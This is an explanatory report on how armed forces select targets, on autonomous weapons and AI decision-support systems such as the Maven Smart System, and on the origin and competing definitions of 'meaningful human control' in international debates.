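# Autonomous target selection, meaningful human control, and the blaming of AI for military strikes

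## What does it mean for a machine to select a target?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes or ranks targets for people, who decide whether to attack. Armed forces use both, and officials, journalists and campaigners often call both "AI". Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they extended the talks for two more years, the Turkish broadcaster A News reported. Decision-support systems drew attention later, through the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and then the US campaign against Iran. On the first day of that campaign, 28 February 2026, a missile struck a school in the town of Minab.

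In a planned attack, many people help select the target, and most of that work happens well before anyone fires. But much of the argument about these systems depends on the verb "select", which suggests one act at one moment.

### How an armed force picks a target

The United States publishes its targeting procedure, and NATO follows a similar one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out six phases, which staffs may repeat or run at the same time.

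The commander begins by setting objectives and priorities. Analysts then study the enemy as a set of connected systems. An air defence network, for instance, includes early-warning radars, missile sites, guns, airfields and communications, and the analysts work out which of these matter most and which are easiest to damage. For each object worth attacking, they open a target folder, an electronic file of intelligence, operational and legal information about it. They also choose aimpoints, normally recorded as coordinates.

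Militaries check targets in two ways. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the object does what the analysts think it does. A commander may ask for vetting where the risk of a mistake is high or where civilians may also use the object, but US doctrine advises against vetting every target, because the agencies lack the capacity. In validation, the more general check, a board confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). Staffs also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools, but the list helps only the places that someone has entered on it.

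Specialists then calculate which type of weapon, and how many, would do the intended damage to the target, and they estimate the harm to civilians nearby. If the expected harm exceeds the limit for that region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Military lawyers advise throughout, so legal review happens at several stages. The commander approves, alters or rejects the list, and units receive their orders. Before anyone releases a weapon, crews and controllers must confirm again that the object is the right one. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage and may recommend a second strike.

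Some targets turn up too late for this process, usually within the current 24 hours. Staffs then use a shorter version, called dynamic targeting, which follows the same general standards but often with less material in the target folder.

### The law behind the checks

Several of these steps exist because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires them. The most relevant duties are in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

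Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and warn civilians where circumstances permit.

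The usual test for "excessive" is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time; there is no formula. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its targeting doctrine has commanders apply the law of war, including proportionality.

An army's air defence radar is a lawful target, but if families live in the next building, the rules of proportionality and precaution govern whether anyone may attack it, when, and with how large a warhead. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) insists in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that human commanders and combatants must make these judgements and remain accountable for them, whatever technical tasks they hand to machines.

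### Which steps software now performs

The best-documented decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, the US military's data and targeting platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, has been the main industry partner since. By March 2026 every US regional command used the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

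Maven puts many streams of intelligence on one map. The deployment at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search drone and satellite images and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. Analysts can confirm or correct the label. When a user picks a detection, a ranking algorithm proposes aircraft or other units that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and can then order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects.

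Software now does much of the searching that fills a target folder, much of the matching of weapons to targets, and part of the assessment. It also helps with checking. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes another Palantir application, used by the US Air Force, whose optional AI tools scan reports and other unstructured data for signs that civilians are present. People still handle validation, legal advice and approval, at least formally.

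Maven has since used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, through Palantir's software to let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, goes further and describes commanders using the combined system to list targets by category, such as radar stations, and rank them by strategic importance. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of this the language model does. CSIS bases its account partly on Palantir's documents and demonstrations, including one from 2023 that showed capabilities the company was still planning.

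The system's users praise its speed. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. It also quotes an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure pace and staffing, but not how often the objects on the target list were correctly identified.

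### Weapons that find their own targets

Maven provides information to a person, whereas an autonomous weapon applies force itself. Under the ICRC's definition, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile. A target profile is the set of sensor readings or data that a system treats as marking a target, and it might consist of a vehicle's shape, heat, speed or radar signals.

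This definition doesn't require AI. The ICRC includes landmines, the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles, the protection systems on some tanks, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. It excludes decision-support systems and weapons that merely navigate by themselves or lock on to a target somebody has already specified.

*Target profiles* (2019), by Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, compares what commanders decide when they use traditional and autonomous weapons. With a traditional gun or bomb, a commander decides where and when force will land, based on where they believe the target to be. With an autonomous weapon, the commander chooses a kind of target, an area and a period of time, and sensor readings determine the rest. Moyes gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that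 explodes under any weight above 10 kilograms. It is meant for soldiers, but a child or a goat can also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, but a tractor can still set it off as well as a tank. A very narrow profile will miss real targets whose readings fall slightly outside it, while a crude one will include things nobody meant to attack, so its user has to be stricter about where to deploy the weapon.

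The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says, "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user." Yet the ICRC also holds that a human always makes the decision to launch, and so to attack. The two statements are compatible because "select" can refer to two different choices. A person chooses the kind of thing to attack and where to look for it, and the machine picks out the individual object.

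*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares when the two technologies are used and what happens when they make mistakes. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, while decision-support systems can shape the objectives, target list and choice of weapon long before it begins. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies an object, an attack can follow immediately, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if people act on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction can blur in practice, depending on how a force uses its systems.

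Three phrases describe a person's role in an attack. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot attack until they approve. A person is "on the loop" if the system attacks by itself while they watch and can stop it; the ICRC finds that almost all autonomous weapons in present use have such a supervisor. A person is "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene after activation, as with a buried mine. Writers use these phrases loosely. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, for example, uses "human-on-the-loop" for decisions where commanders are the final arbiters of lethal force, which most people would call "in the loop". The phrases also describe only the last moments of an attack, so an officer who approves a strike can be "in the loop" without having had any part in deciding which of ten thousand buildings were presented as targets.

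### One radar site, attacked three ways

Suppose that an army wants to destroy an early-warning radar on a hill.

In the first version, a crew flies a drone by remote control. Analysts have found the radar in photographs and opened a folder on it, the board has validated it, and the commander has approved it. The drone's operator studies the video, decides that the dish on the hill is the one in the folder, and fires. Software steadies the camera and guides the missile, but people chose the target at every stage. They may still have chosen wrongly, for instance because they relied on an old photograph.

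In the second version, a computer-vision model marks a shape on the same hill as a probable radar, and the platform places it near the top of a list. An analyst looks at the image and accepts the label. An officer approves the strike, and a missile flies to the coordinates without selecting anything itself. The software picked the candidate from everything in the imagery, and the analyst and officer made it a target. The analyst made their own judgement if they compared the label with other intelligence before accepting it, but added very little if they just clicked through a queue of proposals, and the paperwork could look the same either way.

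In the third version, the army launches a loitering munition to search the district for two hours. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists two anti-radar weapons, the Israeli Harpy and the older American Shrike, among those that make the final selection of a target within limits people set beforehand. This kind of munition detects radar signals and dives at a source that fits its profile. A person chose radars as the class of target, the district and the two hours, and the munition then selected the radar on the hill. It might have selected a radar on a school roof if that one had been transmitting a matching signal, so the commander has to consider distinction, proportionality and precaution before launch for every radar the weapon could meet. This helps explain why armed forces, as the ICRC reports, have mostly used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles,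 radars and warships, and mostly in places without civilians.

### What the word "AI" hides

Only the munition in the third version is an autonomous weapon, and it may contain no AI in the modern sense, since the Shrike dates from the 1960s. The second version uses the most AI but involves no autonomous weapon. Someone who hears that "an AI chose the target" cannot tell which of the three happened.

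Wood and colleagues want writers on military technology to drop the term wherever they can and name the system they mean, because an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another. In their example, bias about how people look is a serious worry for a face-recognition tool but hardly applies to a program that transcribes and summarises intercepted speech. The speech program may instead flag a harmless phrase in a dialect its makers did not know.

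The same is true within a single platform. In Maven, a vision model can mistake a water tank for a radar. Data fusion can copy an outdated database entry onto a new map. US officials have suspected this sort of fault in the Minab strike, and it can happen without machine learning. The ranking algorithm can suggest too heavy a weapon for a crowded street, and a language model can summarise a report wrongly. Engineers would repair each fault differently, and a different person would have the chance to catch each one.

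The broad word still has some merit. The pace of a campaign with a thousand targets a day comes from all the components working together, and a critic who thinks nobody can check targets properly at that pace is objecting to the whole arrangement. But that objection is about tempo, and it does not establish what put a particular building on the list.

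## Where did the demand for meaningful human control come from?

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from April 2013, when Article 36 used it in a critique of British defence policy. The worry behind it is older, as computer scientists and philosophers had been arguing about armed robots for several years before any government published a policy on them.

### Warnings from roboticists and philosophers

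In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, each published an article about the dangers of robots that kill. Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, cited both in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He cited Sharkey for the point that the rule of proportionality is so open-ended, and war so complicated, that a robot trying to apply the rule might behave in ways nobody expected, and Sparrow for the view that it is unethical to use a weapon whose nature makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for what it does.

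Sharkey and Sparrow met the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro in Sheffield in September 2009, and the four founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for talks on an arms control regime and proposed a ban on armed autonomous systems, on the grounds that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

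A year later the committee held a workshop in Berlin, where most participants endorsed a longer text. The Berlin Statement warned of "the loss of human control" over the use of lethal force. It also demanded that at least one person be personally responsible and legally accountable for every decision to use force. The signatories accepted that a treaty might need exceptions, for instance where armed forces had long used automation or where it protected people from an immediate threat. Some participants refused to endorse the statement, and they disagreed about the underlying ethics as well as the wording.

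Other roboticists thought that machines might fight more lawfully than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would keep a military robot within the law of war. A robot doesn't panic or want revenge, and it can risk holding its fire until someone shoots at it. Arkin's proposal was a problem for anyone who wanted a permanent ban, because engineers could in principle overcome the objection that these weapons would break the law more often than people do. A lasting requirement for human control needs some further reason, such as accountability or the belief that a machine should never decide to kill.

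Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic brought the subject to a wider public on 19 November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report. According to Harvard Law School's *IHRC report outlines concerns about killer robots*, the report called for a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons". It argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that help restrain the killing of civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm they did. It cited predictions that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years.

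But the line between future and existing weapons was already unclear. Heyns wrote that no armed force had deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, yet his list of systems in use included the Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar munition.

### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. Campaigners called it the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons. ICRAC's *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* suggested that the Pentagon had designed its approach to pre-empt the report's main argument. The directive's testing rules, approval procedures and glossary must have taken far longer than two days to prepare, though the department may have chosen the release date to pre-empt that argument.

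The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define "appropriate" or "judgment", but it does distinguish autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets that a human operator has selected.

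Semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary approval process. They include homing missiles that lock on after launch, provided that crews use them in a way that makes it likely the missile will encounter only the intended target. If an unmanned vehicle carrying a semi-autonomous weapon loses its communications link, the weapon must not choose targets that no authorised operator had picked.

The directive also allows ordinary approval for two uses of autonomous weapons. They may defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks if humans supervise them and they do not select people as targets. They may also use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as in some forms of electronic attack. For anything else, two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development begins and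 again before it enters service. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can waive most of the conditions for that approval, but not the legal review.

The directive does not require a human always to be "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force, although the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy* said it did. A lethal autonomous weapon could pass the senior review, and the required human judgment could then be a commander's decision to launch it in a particular place for a particular purpose. The Pentagon kept the directive's wording on human judgment when it revised the document in 2023.

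### Why Article 36 added "meaningful"

Lord Astor, a British defence minister, promised the House of Lords on 26 March 2013 that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control".

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The ministry imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. This would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system had properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles. The ministry expected the software to be difficult and expensive to test, but thought the necessary artificial intelligence would probably exist in less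 than 15 years.

A minister could have defended both positions, although they look contradictory. Somebody always decides to send the aircraft and tells it what to look for, so in a loose sense it is under human control. Article 36 pointed out that nobody expects a fully autonomous weapon to operate without a person setting some parameters for its mission, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". In June a minister gave the House of Commons this kind of assurance about defensive weapons with an automatic mode, saying that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters", according to the record in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013).

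The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude human involvement that is real but too slight to matter. Article 36 asked the government to commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and to explain what this involved. At a minimum, the people planning and launching an attack would need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, a person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible would have to answer for the outcome. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control had to be more than pressing a button when a computer signals to do so.

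One attack could include several objects, but on this account control would stop being meaningful if a weapon went on to make further attacks that each needed fresh thought about the target and the circumstances. The group did not claim that every existing automatic weapon failed this test. It discussed ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles, and munitions whose sensors find vehicles. Those who consider such weapons lawful argue that the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and limits where or how long it runs. Article 36 complained that the ministry had never set out how narrow those limits must be, which left room for them to widen gradually.

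Article 36 also argued in the paper that better software would not solve the problem, because proportionality depends on a person's moral judgement, which other people can dispute. In Article 36's view, the law of war gets its force from people choosing to follow rules they could break, and a machine that merely satisfies a test makes no such choice. A government that cares mainly about how many civilians die might still prefer the more accurate weapon. A lower error rate would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the law is for.

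Article 36 published the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch coordinated the new coalition, and nine non-governmental organisations sat on its steering committee. The campaign wanted a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Article 36 also wanted a ban, and argued for it by proposing that states have a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over each attack. A weapon that made such control impossible would be unlawful.

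### Heyns takes the question to the UN

Heyns's report was dated 9 April, two weeks before the launch. It made some of the same arguments in a forum where governments had to respond, though it did not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

He recommended that every state suspend the testing, production, acquisition and use of lethal autonomous robots until governments agreed on an international framework. He also asked the UN to convene a panel of experts, as his predecessor had done in 2010. He praised the American directive as "a form of moratorium", which was generous because the directive's procedure allowed such weapons to be approved.

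Heyns thought that a weapon that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in ordinary clothes might not. He gave more weight to two objections that would remain even if the machines performed well. The first was the danger of a "responsibility vacuum", in which no programmer, manufacturer, commander or politician could properly answer for a death. The second was that "a human being somewhere has to take the decision to initiate lethal force" and take moral responsibility for each life lost. He wrote that if this second objection was right, no level of technical competence could justify the weapons.

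Heyns was also sceptical of supervision. A supervisor may have the power to override a robot, but the robot may decide in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor can't see. He considered such a supervisor out of the loop in practice. Article 36 had similarly objected to ministers who treated setting parameters as control.

The Human Rights Council debated the report on 30 May 2013. According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, this was the first time states had discussed the subject in an international forum. Twenty-four states took part. Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive ban like the one on blinding lasers, and Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium. Britain opposed both measures because it considered existing law sufficient, and Article 36 reported that no other state rejected the moratorium. Several states thought an arms control body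 would be a better forum, and Brazil and France named the CCW. In November the CCW's 117 member states agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014.

### A phrase that many governments could accept

The idea spread quickly once the CCW took up the subject. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a Human Rights Watch memorandum for delegates to the April 2016 CCW meeting, counted at least nine states that referred to human control in 2014 and at least 27 in 2015. Denmark said that all use of force "must remain under meaningful human control". In a 2015 comment on the right to life, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights applied the standard to any autonomy in selecting human targets.

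Only nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban by November 2015. The count of 27 comes from an organisation that wanted a ban. It includes states that used other adjectives, such as "appropriate" or "effective", and states that only asked for more discussion. Even so, many more governments were willing to talk about human control than to support a ban.

UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) helps explain why. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that diplomats could use the phrase without technical knowledge or predictions about what robots would be able to do. Most governments could agree that people should keep some form of control over weapons, and the phrase allowed very different policies. One government could take it to mean that a person must approve every target, while another could hold that people exercise control by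 designing a weapon well and making sure it behaves predictably, with nobody approving individual attacks.

People had also begun to use the phrase more loosely. UNIDIR noticed that speakers were dropping Article 36's last words, "over individual attacks", and talking about control over weapon systems, or over their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. An army that has thoroughly tested a loitering munition and can recall it at any time has some control over the system, but it may still have no control over which of two vehicles on a road the munition attacks.

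The term "meaningful human control" could be useful even if it was vague. UNIDIR pointed out that the law of war already contains terms that its treaties leave undefined, such as "unnecessary suffering", and states have built rules on them. But those rules depend on some shared sense of what the words cover, and governments had not reached one for meaningful human control. The Czech Republic wanted decisions to kill to stay under such control, but said in the same statement that the challenge was to establish what this would entail. Japan warned that consensus would not be easy.

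Campaigners were less flexible about what the phrase meant. Human Rights Watch held that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee meaningful human control, and treated a call for a ban as equivalent to a call for control. Governments that liked the phrase because it left the matter open had reason to be wary of this reading.

### Control or judgment?

The United States and Israel asked the CCW to use the phrase "appropriate human judgment" instead of "meaningful human control." The United States was repeating the wording of its own directive. Human Rights Watch reports that Israel considered a separate requirement of meaningful human control unnecessary because people already exercise judgment when they design, test and deploy a weapon.

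Human Rights Watch thought that the phrases using "control" and "judgment" seemed to aim at the same idea, but that "control" was more likely to include the power to reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. UNIDIR called "judgment" the more passive word.

The American directive suggests a more specific reason for the preference. Its glossary uses the words "human control" to define semi-autonomous weapons, where a person keeps control over the decision to select individual targets or specific groups of them. It defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets without further human input. Accepting a duty of human control over individual attacks would have brought the United States close to giving up the category of weapon that its senior review was meant to consider. Requiring "judgment over the use of force" would not have done so, because a commander can exercise that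 judgment before launch.

Armed forces also had to consider the weapons they already owned. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst whom UNIDIR cites, noted that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail the minimum standards for meaningful control that one participant had proposed at the 2014 meeting. A strict definition could have outlawed weapons that nobody at the talks was trying to ban, while one loose enough to allow them all might not have limited new weapons either.

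### The guiding principles of 2019

The CCW moved from informal meetings to a Group of Governmental Experts in 2017, but the group still could not settle the basic terms. The chair's summary of its 2019 session recorded "several different views on the need for definitions" (quoted in Frank Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink*, 2021). Sauer favours a binding duty to keep meaningful human control, but argues that it is hard to negotiate, partly because it needs new diplomatic language and partly because states do not want to give up the military value of autonomy.

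In November 2019 the member states endorsed eleven guiding principles. Because the CCW decides by consensus, the text had to be acceptable both to governments that wanted a ban and to those that opposed any new law. The principles are not legally binding and do not include the phrase "meaningful human control". They refer to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. This wording was compatible with Israel's position, since those stages include design and testing.

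The principles are firmer about responsibility. States agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", so a government may not excuse a wrongful strike by saying that the weapon chose the target. But the principle does not specify who must answer for the strike, or require that person to have had any particular degree of control over it. Nine years earlier, the Berlin Statement had gone further and called for at least one accountable person behind every decision to use force.

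## What makes human control meaningful?

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that a person sitting in a room does not have meaningful control over a weapon if they fire it by pressing a button each time a light bulb comes on. The person does not know why the bulb lit up or what the weapon will hit. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) use this example in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, to explain what the word "meaningful" excludes.

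There is less agreement about what this person lacks. On some accounts the person needs more knowledge, and on others, time to think or the power to stop an attack. On one philosophical account, meaningful control also depends on whether the machine responds to the right things.

### What the user has to know

Article 36 expanded its 2013 minimum standard into four elements for the CCW's meeting in April 2016. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Heather Roff and Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes, present the same four elements as general conditions for controlling any technology.

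- The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users can expect it to respond in certain ways, it seldom fails and does little harm when it does, and the people who actually operate it can understand how it works.
- The user must have accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon, and the place where it will operate. This includes the target profile and the way the weapon applies force, because a large explosion endangers neighbours whom a narrow projectile would miss.
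- A person must judge and act while that information is still current, and there must be some way to intervene in time.
- People must be accountable for the result. This applies to the commander, but also to those who build and maintain the weapon or supply the information.

Predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. Article 36 argues that, in equally complex places, a weapon that searches a larger area or operates for longer is less predictable, so its user has less control. People may enter the area, or the commander may no longer want the attack. But a large stretch of sea can be easier to understand than a small part of a town. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, proposes a similar test based on time, geography and discernment.

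Roff and Moyes interpret the third element loosely. They let "timely" mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they accept that another system, rather than a person, might intervene.

Article 36 is stricter about how much a single human judgement can cover. It still requires a new judgement for each attack, because the law of war binds people and not machines. But the law doesn't specify how large an attack can be. If an army could treat a week-long search of a whole province as one attack, a commander could approve it based on its expected overall results, even though some strikes within it would be unlawful on their own. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will stretch the concept of an attack in this way, and that reviews of new weapons will not prevent it, because the reviewers would apply the same stretched concept.

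None of this determines how much information or predictability is enough. Roff and Moyes say that decision will be political.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* distinguishes three ways a person's knowledge can fall short. The operator may not understand the system, may trust it too much, or may not know enough about the surroundings to intervene correctly. Better training might solve the first problem, but an operator would not learn from it that a family has just moved into the building next to the target.

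### Should the standard fit weapons already in use?

Horowitz and Scharre first asked what kind of control people have over the weapons that armed forces use without controversy. They concluded that meaningful human control has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Third, designers have tested the weapon and trainers have prepared the operators well enough for the operators to control its use effectively.

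Horowitz and Scharre contrast this with the standard that ICRAC, the scientists' committee, proposed in 2014. ICRAC wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, to think actively about each attack with enough time to deliberate, and to be able to suspend or abort it quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. They still consider the pilot to be in control, because the pilot uses the information from those systems, together with knowledge of the missile and the situation, to judge whether to fire.

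ICRAC's standard seems too strict if it applies to every weapon. But people don't necessarily have enough control over a weapon just because armed forces already use it. Roff and Moyes leave open how far current practice should shape future expectations. The history of the British Brimstone missile is a reason for caution. An early version could only search for targets by itself and was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let people select the target with a laser.

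Horowitz and Scharre also identify a disagreement about the purpose of meaningful human control. Some people see it as a way to make sure that armed forces obey existing law, while others see it as an additional requirement, so that a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be unlawful because people had too little control over it. Horowitz and Scharre don't take a side, but their test for information requires only that the operator know enough to act lawfully, which wouldn't be enough for someone who thinks that a machine should never decide to kill.

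### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its idea of control from the philosophy of free will. According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A phobia can violate the first condition by keeping someone indoors even when they see a reason to go out and help a stranger. Brainwashing can violate the second, because the person may respond to reasons but through a process that isn't theirs. The paper treats an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people act, and adapts both conditions to it.

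The first condition, tracking, requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices or layers of software lie between a person and the final effect.

To explain what it means to respond to something, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that a commander uses a sensor system to find out whether children are near a target. The system tracks the presence of children if two statements are true:

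- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

Both statements are about what would happen in a range of possible situations, so a good record in past tests is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and labelled new pictures correctly. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

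A weapon has to track moral reasons as well as facts. If a change in the situation removed the commander's good reason to attack, the weapon's behaviour would have to change too. A munition that reacts only to radar signals may detect radars almost perfectly and still fail this condition near a school, because the presence of pupils would not affect its behaviour.

The second condition, tracing, requires designers to build the system so that people can always trace an outcome back to "at least one human along the chain of design and operation". The idea comes from cases where someone loses control through an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we can trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

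Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to an airline pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot must check, or have someone else check, whether the system will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who neglected this may be responsible for a crash they could no longer prevent. If the pilot did everything properly, responsibility may instead lie with an inspector or with designers who did not properly understand their own system. A name on a form is therefore not enough, because the person to whom responsibility is traced must have been able to understand the system and to see that others could hold them to account for what it did.

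Tracking doesn't always require a weapon to follow its operator's reasons, because the relevant reasons could be a designer's or a legislator's. A weapon that refused an officer's order to fire on an ambulance could therefore be under better human control than one that obeyed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals, so although a weapon needs such control to be acceptable, having it doesn't make an attack right.

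The main difficulty is showing that a weapon meets the conditions. Nobody can test it in every situation it might encounter, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest only that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for reliability. They also acknowledge that people who accept the definition may disagree about which moral reasons are relevant, and so about whether a particular weapon tracks those reasons.

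### Limits and levels of control

Commanders need criteria they can check before a launch. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, proposes practical limits on what a weapon may target, how long it may operate and over what area, as well as requirements for human supervision. These limits make tracking less demanding, because a weapon that cannot recognise civilians is much less dangerous if it operates for ten minutes in a place civilians cannot reach.

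A graded model goes further and matches the degree of control to the weapon and its use. It gives people three roles. They must be able to prevent a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, be in a position where criminal law can hold them responsible, and make decisions about life and death themselves. The model adapts five levels of control from ICRAC's co-founder Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
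2. Software suggests several targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within the limits of the mission, without further human involvement.

Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed on an exception. Exceptions would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 could be acceptable for purely defensive weapons that fire only at objects. Level 3 could be acceptable for targets that people had chosen in advance, or for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas. Loitering, machine learning and swarming would be reasons to require more control. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the area and time were so restricted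 that the user was really choosing the target, as when someone fires a group of missiles at a specified line of tanks.

The strict default would prevent an army from deploying a new kind of weapon just because no rule mentions it yet. But it would make each exception depend on agreement among states that have been unable to agree even on basic definitions.

### Three cases

The table applies these criteria to three cases. The first is a ship's defensive gun that shoots at incoming missiles while its crew watches and can switch it off. The second is a munition that can search for radar signals for up to nine hours without further human action, like the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli Harpy. The third is software that produces a long list of proposed targets, which an officer approves one by one. Most entries are inferences from the criteria, since few of the authors discuss all three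 cases.

| Criterion | Ship's defensive gun | Munition searching a wide area for hours | Long list approved one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable technology | Good, because few objects at sea resemble an incoming missile | Worse with every extra hour and kilometre | Depends on how well the officer understands the software's errors |
| Enough information to judge lawfulness | Yes, if the crew knows what else is nearby | Perhaps at launch, but it may be out of date by the time of the strike | Only if the officer sees the evidence for each target |
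| Timely intervention | The crew can switch the gun off but may not have time to assess each missile | Only if someone can monitor and recall it | Yes, but a longer list leaves less time for each target |
| Tracking | Good while speed and course reliably indicate a threat | Poor near civilians, because it responds only to radar signals | The officer can respond to reasons the software misses |
| Tracing | To the commander who activated it | To the commander who launched it, if they understood the risks | To the approving officer, or to others if they supplied bad information |
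| Limits on target, time and area | Narrow | Narrow target profile, but wide limits on time and area | Commanders have to set them separately |
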